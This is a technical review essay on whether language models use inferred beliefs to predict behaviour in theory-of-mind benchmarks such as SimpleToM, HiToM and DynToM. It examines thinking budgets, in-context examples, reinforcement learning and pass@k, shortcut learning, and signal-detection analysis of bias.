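|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7 | 51.0 |

Both thinking models scored more than 14 points higher when the answer options were removed, although this made lucky guesses much harder. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score when the options were shown but raised it by 12 points when they weren't. So whether thinking appears to help can depend on the question format.

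The researchers conclude that answer options lead reasoning models to match instead of deduce. The token limit makes this result harder to interpret too. Going through 15 containers uses many tokens, and a model that skips this step is more likely to finish within the limit. Both explanations may be true, and knowing how long the answers are without options would help to separate them.

This matters for SimpleToM, where one of the options mentions the mold. A reasoning model that looks for reasons to support each option would find many for reporting the mold. Asking what Mary will do next without offering options would avoid this problem and also avoid mentioning the mold. None of the published tests of reasoning models on SimpleToM does this.

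### Two ways to control the thinking

The best cap varied by model and benchmark, so the researchers looked for a method that adapts to the question. Reasoning models tend to write "wait" when they are about to check or reconsider something. The team's first method, Slow-to-Fast, steps in when the model is about to write its third "wait" and inserts a sentence that makes it stop and answer.

| Model | HiToM, before and after | ToMATO, before and after | ToMBench, before and after |
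|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 | 77.3 → 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 |

The R1-Distill models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The method raised one model's HiToM score by 13 points but had little effect elsewhere, and it made the Llama model slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks.

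On HiToM, Qwen3-8B gained 7.6 points with Slow-to-Fast, which counts "wait", and 22.5 with the simple cap. The cap's advantage makes more sense if the main problem is unfinished answers, because a model can run out of tokens without writing "wait" three times but can't exceed a cap. If the main problem were repeated second-guessing, we might expect Slow-to-Fast to help more, since that is what it interrupts.

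The second method, Think-to-Match, adds a step. The model first thinks without seeing the options. The program shows them only once the model has finished or has written "wait" too often, and the model then picks the option closest to its conclusion.

This improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. In a HiToM story, the pepper can only be in a handful of places, so a model that reasons correctly will find its answer among the options. Questions in the other benchmarks are more open, and the model had been using the options to work out what kind of answer to look for. In one ToMBench story, two girls are watching other children on a playground, and the question is why one smiles at the other. Without the options, the model reasoned that the smile might mean they had agreed to go to the park, which none of the options mentioned.

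SimpleToM's answer options may lead a model to think about the mold, but they also narrow the question to whether Mary will pay or report the mold.

### Knowing when to think

Gong and colleagues hope that models will learn to choose how much to think about each question. They point out that Qwen3-32B gets different questions right with thinking on than with it off. Of the 240 questions with four levels of belief, it answered 58 correctly both ways, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. If it always chose the right setting, it would get 146 right, or 61%, compared with 45% with thinking always on and 40% with it always off.

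I doubt that this much is achievable. If the two settings succeeded independently, we would expect them to share about 43 correct answers, and they shared 58. On such hard questions, success with one setting only weakly predicts success with the other. Some of the difference may reflect real strengths of thinking and not thinking, but some may be luck, which no model could predict when choosing a setting. Running each setting twice would show how much the answers vary by chance.

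On SimpleToM, choosing the right amount of thinking would not help much by itself, because the model would still need to recognize that Mary's knowledge matters.

### Naming beliefs and applying them

The results on the three benchmarks mostly measure how well models name mental states. Chung and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by the ability they require, and classed 152 of their 730 ToMBench questions and none of their HiToM or ToMATO questions as applying a mental state to behavior. A reasoning model that tracks four levels of belief may therefore still be much worse at applying beliefs than at naming them.

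GPT-5.6-Luna seems to be such a model. On HiToM's belief questions, it got 60.5%, the best score of the twelve models that Chung and colleagues tested, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 37.1%. But on SimpleToM's applied questions, Luna got only 31.0%, while V4-Flash got 55.4%. The HiToM sample had only 124 belief questions, but Luna's 23-point lead over V4-Flash there is too large to be sampling error.

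Thinking helps a good deal on ToMBench's belief questions, which are closer to SimpleToM's mental-state question. R1 got 90.2% and V3 81.2%, and Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3% with thinking on. But large models already answer SimpleToM's mental-state question almost perfectly without thinking, so better belief inference can do little to close the gap between inferring beliefs and using them. These models need to use the belief to predict what Mary will do. The evidence that reasoning training helps with this is limited to two models that predict behavior well, o1-preview and R1, while four others do no better than GPT-4.5-preview.

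## Whether examples and training add the ability or bring it out

A language model's answer depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A prompt changes only the text. So if GPT-4o predicts far more actions correctly when reminded of what a person believes, it must already have been able to infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary does not know." This is the main argument that models have a latent capacity to use beliefs, one they don't show by default but do show under some prompts or after light training.

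The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to, because a prompt may supply part of the solution. The model's success then shows only that it can do the rest. For example, if the prompt ended with the sentence "Mary will pay for the chips," almost any model would get the behavior question right with unchanged weights, but we would learn only that it can copy from a text.

Some kinds of help leave the model more to work out than others. An instruction to consider what each person is aware of only points the model to what is relevant. A belief reminder supplies an intermediate answer, although the model itself gave that answer when asked.

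Solved examples are harder to interpret. A similar question with its correct answer may lead the model to consider what the person knows, but it may also show which kind of option is usually right. In SimpleToM, the correct action is always the one that an unaware person would take, so a model could learn from a single example to pick the more ordinary action without considering anyone's beliefs. An example about the same story may also give away facts that the model should have inferred.

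### Solved examples and small weight updates

Saxena and colleagues designed their study around two hypotheses. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to infer a behavior from a mental state. The latent-competence hypothesis is that they have the relevant social knowledge but don't apply it consistently in ordinary use. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B on SimpleToM, HiToM and two further benchmarks, OpenToM and DynToM.

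In one OpenToM story, Diego moves a scarf from a basket to a donation bin while Amir watches. The model has to infer how Amir feels about this and whether, from his point of view, the basket is now less full. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes, and its questions cover how their beliefs, emotions and intentions change.

Before each test question, the researchers gave the model other questions with their answers. On SimpleToM, they gave one behavior question from the same family of scenarios. On the other benchmarks, they gave up to four questions about the same story or series of scenes. In one method, called in-context learning, they put the answered questions in the prompt. In the other, they briefly trained the model on them before it answered. This training ran for three steps and adjusted only small add-on matrices in the top quarter of the model's layers, leaving the original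 weights fixed. The researchers undid the training before the next test question.

They compared two training losses (a loss is the quantity that training reduces). The first, action reconstruction, rewards the model for favoring the correct option:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \log \frac{\exp(s_{j,y_j})}{\sum_{c} \exp(s_{j,c})}$$

Here $S$ is the set of answered questions, $s_{j,c}$ is the log-probability the model gives to option $c$ of question $j$, and $y_j$ is the correct option. The fraction is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to all the options. If a model gives the correct option, "Pay for the chips", a probability of 0.02 and "Report the moldy chips" 0.08, the correct share is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.61. Raising the share to 0.5 would lower the loss to about 0.69.

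The second loss trains the model to predict each token $z_{j,t}$ of the stories from the tokens before it, where $T$ is the total number of predicted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTL}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{t} \log p(z_{j,t} \mid z_{j,<t})$$

This loss includes no questions or answers, so the comparison shows whether the model benefits from the answers or just from seeing more such stories. Training on the stories alone raised no model's overall score by more than 0.2 points. Training on the answers raised HiToM scores by 13.0 points for Llama and 14.7 for GPT-oss, but did not raise Qwen's. On the other benchmarks, it added at most 2.7 points.

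The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on SimpleToM's applied questions. "Updates" means training on the answers.

| Model and question | Default | Reminder | Solved example | Updates | Reminder and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, behavior | 28.9 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 37.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, behavior | 50.7 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B, behavior | 69.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 77.3 |
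| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 26.2 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judgment | 74.0 | 85.4 | 45.4 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B, judgment | 3.1 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 5.3 | 18.7 |

Llama names the belief in 99.4% of the stories by default, so its gap on behavior is 70.5 points. The reminder closes 49% of this gap, the reminder with updates closes 58%, and updates alone close only 12%. The updates come from one question with two options, whose answer carries at most one bit of information, so Llama is very unlikely to have learned from them how beliefs lead to actions. The updates more likely changed how it uses what it already knows, or which sort of option it prefers.

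The judgment scores make the second explanation more plausible for the solved examples. Showing Llama one solved behavior question raises its behavior score by 37 points but lowers its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen's judgment score falls further, from 74.0% to 45.4%. If the example had led these models to consider what the character knows, their judgment scores should not have fallen. They seem to have learned something that helps only with behavior questions, such as a preference for ordinary actions.

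GPT-oss doesn't fit this account, because the example also improves its judgments. Its judgment score rises further, to 42.2%, when the example comes from a different family of scenarios, but this is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Saxena and colleagues report that adding updates to the reminder raises the overall score by 1.3 to 5.5 points. The largest gain, Qwen's, is weak evidence that updates help models apply beliefs. About two-thirds of it comes from the mental-state questions, where Qwen's score rises from 83.6% to 94.7%, while its behavior and judgment scores rise by only 4.4 and 1.0 points. The mental-state gain is puzzling, because those questions don't include a reminder and updates alone left the score at 83.0%.

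### Examples from the same story and from other stories

On the other three benchmarks, solved examples usually helped Llama and Qwen more than updates did. The researchers also tried examples from unrelated stories, which can't reveal facts about the test story. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Default | Updates | Examples, same story | Examples, other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
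| Llama-3.1-8B, HiToM | 41.4 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HiToM | 40.7 | 40.7 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-oss-20B, HiToM | 32.6 | 47.3 | 39.5 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenToM | 42.5 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenToM | 40.5 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B, OpenToM | 35.6 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DynToM | 19.7 | 20.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DynToM | 35.7 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
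| GPT-oss-20B, DynToM | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.6 |

On HiToM, Llama gains 18.9 points from examples about the same story but only 1.1 from examples about other stories. Qwen's gain on OpenToM likewise falls from 19.9 points to 1.8 when the examples are about other stories. In a HiToM story, learning where one character thinks the pepper is narrows down where another could think it is. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from partial answers rather than better reasoning. The updates on HiToM also used answers about the same story, so their gains may have the same source.

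On DynToM, by contrast, Llama and Qwen keep about five-sixths of their gains when the examples come from elsewhere. Those examples must teach or bring out something more general, though it could be just the usual form of correct answers.

### When correct mental states are not enough

DynToM also directly tests the effect of supplying intermediate answers. In one series of scenes, Henry, a business analyst at a hotel, becomes suspicious of some guests. He learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, then hears about thefts by staff and eventually confronts the culprit. An easy question is what Henry believes in the first scene, and a harder one is how his belief changes over all five. With seven or eight options per question, guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

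For the harder questions, Saxena and colleagues added a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. These totals also include the easy questions, but a large gain on the harder ones would still have raised them noticeably.

On SimpleToM, large models predict most actions correctly when the prompt states the belief. Here, the models get most answers wrong even though the prompt contains every relevant mental state. This might suggest that they can't reason about how mental states change.

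But Llama got 32.6% with a few solved examples and only 22.0% with the table, so at least some of its failures with the table were avoidable. The models also had to choose an option without first reasoning in writing, and relating twenty table entries to each other in one step is hard. They might do better if they could work through the scenes one at a time.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that standard testing understates what these models can achieve, which supports the view that the models have latent competence on some tasks. But they caution that an intervention may succeed even if the original weights lacked some of the necessary knowledge, and may fail for reasons other than an intrinsic deficit. They leave open the possibility that limited capacity explains the failures. Their tests cover only multiple-choice questions.

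### Sampling a model many times

Reinforcement learning changes a model much more than three small updates do. Developers have the model write several solutions to each problem, check the answers with a program, and adjust the weights to make successful solutions more likely. This might teach the model new ways of reasoning, or just make it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Researchers have debated this mostly for mathematics and code.

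Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The model before training is called the base model. A single attempt at each problem can't settle the matter, because a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts would usually appear unable to solve it. They therefore used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

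$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.01$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. A model can therefore have a high pass@256 on a problem it rarely solves, but it has to solve the problem on most attempts to have a high pass@1.

In practice, nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ samples would include at least one of them:

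$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four samples is correct, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a test set of hard mathematics problems changed during training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

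Training nearly triples the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns with other models, and in code and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

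They conclude that current reinforcement learning finds the base model's good solutions more efficiently but does not add new kinds of reasoning. However, the distilled model they tested, which was trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, beat its base model even with many attempts.

On this account, a reasoning model that considers Mary's knowledge without a hint has learned to do reliably what its base model does occasionally. This is close to de Haan and colleagues' view that reasoning training makes models more robust.

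### Replies to the pass@k argument

One reply is that pass@k gives the base model credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The paper used another language model to check the reasoning and found that a base model often reached the right answer through flawed steps.

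Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. The sample is small and the problems are fairly easy, but luck clearly doesn't explain all of the base models' success.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model's overall pass@256 could fall even while it learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that score, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which may leave it unable to solve other problems.

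They found evidence of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training, the model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Still, a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems. More samples would reduce this doubt but could not remove it.

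Other researchers have tried to reconcile the two sides. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning extends what a model can do if earlier training didn't already cover the task well and the practice problems are neither too easy nor too hard. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, then widens it if training continues long enough.

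Pass@k would be of little use on SimpleToM because a model that guessed at random between "reasonable" and "not reasonable" would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. To find out whether a base model could already judge Mary correctly, researchers would have to count only the attempts that reach the right answer by reasoning that she doesn't know about the mold.

### Having the parts without combining them

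In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but never combines them, Qu calls this a composition problem. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it probably has to learn those first.

To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning then made no difference to two of the models, because they never produced a correct solution to reward. The third improved, and it had already solved a few of the training problems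 before reinforcement learning began.

Showing the models some solved combinations changed this. With 100 solved combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that rate to 45.2%.

SimpleToM's behavior questions look like a mild composition problem, since large models can infer a belief and usually predict an action from it, but don't reliably do one after the other. Qu proposes measuring such problems by giving a model the first steps of a solution and checking how much more often it completes the rest, which is what the belief reminder tests. Because large models already predict about half or more of the actions correctly, reinforcement learning would have plenty of correct answers to reward. It might need more help to get started on judgment questions, where some models are right only a tenth of the time.

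The experiment also shows why failing a test of one step is weak evidence that a model can't do that step. Some of Qu's models learned the adding operation only from solved combinations. They used it correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to do it alone. Llama could likewise have done poorly with DynToM's table because the question was asked in an unfamiliar way.

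### Training small models on theory-of-mind questions

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 theory of mind questions. Most of the questions were in the style of HiToM, and the rest came from ExploreToM, a benchmark built by searching for story structures that are difficult for models. They rewarded the models for answering correctly and for using a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models to output the correct answers without reasoning.

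The HiToM-style training questions involved at most three levels of belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new questions with four.

| Model | Default | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M (long-context version) | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

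GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same questions. After either kind of training, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored far higher.

The small models improved without tracking beliefs more carefully in writing. As the 1.5B model's score on the original HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, its replies became 88% shorter. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the prompt's structure. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in all the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

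The 7B models kept writing full explanations. To test whether these contained useful reasoning, the researchers gave the long-context model's explanations to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score on the questions with four levels rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still scored 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. With the 3B model's explanations, also without their conclusions, it scored 55.8%. The larger model's explanations evidently contained information about the story that another model could use.

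But fine-tuning worked about as well without written reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore suspect that models can solve these benchmarks by exploiting patterns in the stories, many of which come from templates. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on a test of grade-school mathematics to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested how far such gains carry over. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven combinations of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Scores rose sharply on whichever benchmarks were in the training data. On OpenToM, which they left out of training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% with step-by-step prompting.

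The benefit of training disappeared when the form of the question changed. After training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, the model got 91.5% of them right. For the same kind of conversation, when it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

The HiToM results are stranger, because the model did better on questions with more levels of belief. After training on one to three levels, it got 73.3% of one-level questions right, 77.5% of two-level, 86.7% of three-level and 94.2% of four-level questions. This pattern, like DeepSeek-V3's HiToM scores, suggests a shortcut. When Sarangi and Salam trained the model only on four-level questions, its score on one-level questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. They conclude that it had learned regularities of the template stories, which are probably more pronounced in questions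 with more levels.

This casts doubt on some of the generalization that Lu and colleagues found. Their models also improved on ToMi, a benchmark left out of the training data. But ToMi's stories, like the training stories, come from templates and describe people moving objects between containers. The models may have learned a shortcut that works on both benchmarks, in which case training would have neither added an ability to track beliefs nor brought one out.

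Neither study measured behavior and judgment separately, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning on such questions would narrow the gap. A useful experiment would be to train a model only on behavior questions, using stories in which some characters know the hidden fact and others don't, and then test its judgments. If those improved too, the model would probably have learned to use what the character knows, rather than learned which kind of action is usually correct.

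## Whether the gains come from the belief or from the cue

A prompt can raise a model's SimpleToM score without getting it to infer what any character knows. Because no character in the stories knows the hidden fact, a model could score 100% on the behavior and judgment questions with the rule "choose what an ignorant person would do, and call it reasonable." The directed prompt might mainly trigger this rule.

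The mental-state question has the same weakness. The right answer is "no" in all 1,147 stories, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. GPT-3.5 scored 36.5%, so not every model tends to answer "no". Still, the larger models' high scores don't prove that they work out what Mary can see.

The rule can't explain the errors models make by default, since a model that followed it would never call Mary's purchase unreasonable. The objection casts doubt only on the gains from prompts.

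### Adding characters who know

Suppose researchers paired 100 SimpleToM stories with 100 new ones in which the character knows the hidden fact. In one of the new stories, Mary lifts the lid and looks at the chips before she walks to the cashier. She will probably report the mold, and paying would be unreasonable. The rule still predicts that she will pay and labels this reasonable. It gets all 100 original stories right but all 100 new ones wrong, so its score falls to 50%.

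| Way of answering | Character unaware | Character aware | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that everybody knows the fact | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Assume that nobody knows it | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Guess | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Work out what the character knows and use it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gu and colleagues deliberately left out such stories, for the same reason that psychologists prefer to test false beliefs rather than true ones. If Mary has seen the mold, a model that uses only the presence of mold, and not her beliefs, will also predict that she reports it.

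This is a good reason to also test characters who don't know the fact, but it doesn't justify leaving out those who do. To do well on both kinds of story, a model has to tell whether the character knows the fact, because answering from the facts fails when the character is unaware and assuming ignorance fails when the character is aware.

Much of the work for a balanced test is done, because the crowd workers have already checked the "aware" actions, which would be the right answers for the new stories. Some stories also include a second person who knows. For example, the sports therapist who recommends the recovery cream knows about the banned substance, so researchers could ask what the therapist would do if offered the cream before a drug test.

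A balanced test could also show which shortcut a model takes. The model might favor ordinary actions and mild judgments without considering anyone's beliefs, or it might assume that Mary is ignorant and reason correctly from there. In the second case, it would be bad at inferring beliefs but good at using them, and the explicit-to-applied gap is about using them. Asking the mental-state question about characters who know would help distinguish the two shortcuts. If a model answers that Mary knows about the mold but still predicts that she will pay, it isn't using her belief.

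### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no decisions, separates how well somebody distinguishes two situations from how much they favor one answer. Let $H$ be the proportion of stories about unaware characters in which the model chooses the unaware action, and $F$ the proportion of stories about aware characters in which it makes that same choice. Sensitivity, $d'$, and bias, $c$, are

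$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A $d'$ of zero means the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of story. A negative $c$ means it leans toward assuming ignorance, and a positive $c$ means it leans toward assuming knowledge.

SimpleToM measures only $H$. The directed prompt raised GPT-4o's $H$ on behavior from 49.5% to 87.4%, but nobody has measured its $F$. The next table assumes a default $F$ of 5% and shows three possible effects of the prompt.

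| Hypothetical case | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.5 | 5.0 | 1.63 | 0.83 | 72 |
| The prompt mainly improves sensitivity | 87.4 | 5.0 | 2.79 | 0.25 | 91 |
| The prompt changes only the bias | 87.4 | 31.3 | 1.63 | −0.33 | 78 |
| The prompt removes all sensitivity | 87.4 | 87.4 | 0 | −1.15 | 50 |

SimpleToM would report the same 38-point gain in all three cases. Researchers could distinguish the cases with a balanced test, but they would need to look at more than overall accuracy. Even when only the bias changes, accuracy rises by six points, because the model was too inclined to assume knowledge by default.

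### Rewording the judgment question

A model's preference for a particular word, such as "no" or "not," probably doesn't explain the default errors, since none of the alternative wordings of the judgment question raised scores above 30%. The right answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the question is whether paying was wrong rather than whether it was reasonable, so a general preference for either answer can't explain them.

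For some versions, Gu and colleagues generated the wrong option by asking a model to describe, in a word or two, the behavior of someone who knew the hidden fact. "Irresponsible" fairly describes a shopper who knowingly buys moldy chips, so a model that chooses it for Mary is judging her as if she knew about the mold.

These results concern the errors that prompts are meant to fix. Gu and colleagues don't report how well the reminder or the directed prompt works with the other wordings, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold with those wordings.

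### The word "thinks"

The best evidence that a single word can act as a cue comes from simpler stories. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) introduced a set of passages in which a character puts an object in one place and somebody else moves it. The character sees the move in half of the passages and is away in the other half. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the." Researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the old and new locations.

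In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on the 192 passages. Only 14 reliably distinguished characters who had seen the move from characters who hadn't. The models averaged 56.4% correct and the best got 74.5%, while people got 82.7%.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location when the sentence said "thinks." Based on the team's coefficients, the odds of that answer were about 2.8 times as high with the word for people and 2.9 times as high for the median model. The old location is correct only if John didn't see the move, so this tendency improves accuracy when his belief is false and reduces it when his belief is true. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it isn't there, because a speaker who was sure would normally say where it is. Models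 could learn this from ordinary text. The effect was stronger in larger models, which were also more accurate overall.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tracks this lean through the training of OLMo 2, an open model family. Late in the first stage of training, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly became less accurate on true-belief passages with "thinks," while its accuracy on false-belief passages rose. At the end of that stage, its accuracy on false-belief passages was above chance only with "thinks," and was systematically below chance with "looks for."

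The model shows an apparent explicit-to-applied gap, since it can say where John thinks the book is but not where he will look. The true-belief passages suggest that part of its success on the first question comes from the word "thinks", which pushes it toward the old location whether or not John saw the move. If something similar happens on SimpleToM's mental-state question, the gap measured there is partly a difference in bias between two questions.

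Rivière and colleagues also changed the last sentence to be about the character who had moved the object and therefore knows where it is. The model still leaned toward the old location, both when the other character had a false belief and when the sentence said "thinks." It seems to have detected that someone in the story was mistaken without tracking which character it was.

Fine-tuning OLMo 2 13B into an assistant markedly improved its answers to false-belief passages that use "looks for," which gives the model no mental verb as a cue. The cue therefore doesn't account for all of the model's ability.

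These findings may not apply to SimpleToM's prompts, because the OLMo models are much smaller than GPT-4o and "aware" works differently from "thinks." Saying that Mary is aware of the mold implies that the mold is there. The phrase "aware or not aware of" could still suggest that somebody is ignorant, but we would need a test with informed characters to find out.

### Reasoning models that assume too much ignorance

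In *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), ordinary models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, even when the prompt stated what each character had perceived. Some reasoning models now do worse on true beliefs than on false ones.

When Kim and colleagues tested thought tracing on their reworded version of ToMi, they also recorded separate scores for true and false beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints these scores, which are for the models without thought tracing.

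| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

o1-preview gets every false-belief question right, while GPT-4o gets more than half of them wrong. But o1-preview gets nearly two-thirds of the true-belief questions wrong, and its average is less than nine points above GPT-4o's.

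The two o3-mini rows show why true-belief controls matter. More thinking raises the model's false-belief score by 37 points and lowers its true-belief score by the same amount. If its wrong answers name the object's other location, its bias goes from almost none ($c = 0.04$) to a strong lean toward assuming ignorance ($c = -1.57$). Its estimated sensitivity also rises, from 0.7 to 2.0, but that estimate depends heavily on a nearly perfect false-belief score. If that score were 97.5% instead of 99.5%, the estimated sensitivity would be 1.4.

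Kim and colleagues associated greater reasoning effort with worse true-belief scores, but de Haan and colleagues point out that o1's true-belief score rises from 37% to 49% with more effort. Its false-belief score hardly changes.

o1's results make it less likely that o1-preview did well on SimpleToM because it tends to assume ignorance. On the reworded ToMi, o1 is almost as biased toward assuming ignorance as o1-preview, yet it did 25 points worse at predicting actions in SimpleToM. If that bias applied to every kind of story, it should have helped both models on SimpleToM. ToMi's stories closely resemble the Sally-Anne task and SimpleToM's don't, so the familiar form of the story may trigger the assumption.

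### Stories that only look like false-belief tests

Tomer Ullman's altered stories are useful here because they keep the form of a false-belief test but let the character know the truth. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam." She reads the label and is delighted. The question is what she loves eating, and the right answer is ice cream, because she can see it.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) changed such stories one step at a time to find out which inference the models failed to make. They used 14 scenarios and sampled 20 answers to each version. The table shows results for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

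| Version of the story | GPT-4, % correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with a transparent container | 20.4 |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20.0 |
| Anna also looks at the container | 40.4 |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27.1 |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 55.7 |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 89.6 |

GPT-4's default score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it consistently treats Anna as if the label had fooled her. Stating that Anna recognizes what is inside helps, but explaining that the container is see-through makes no difference.

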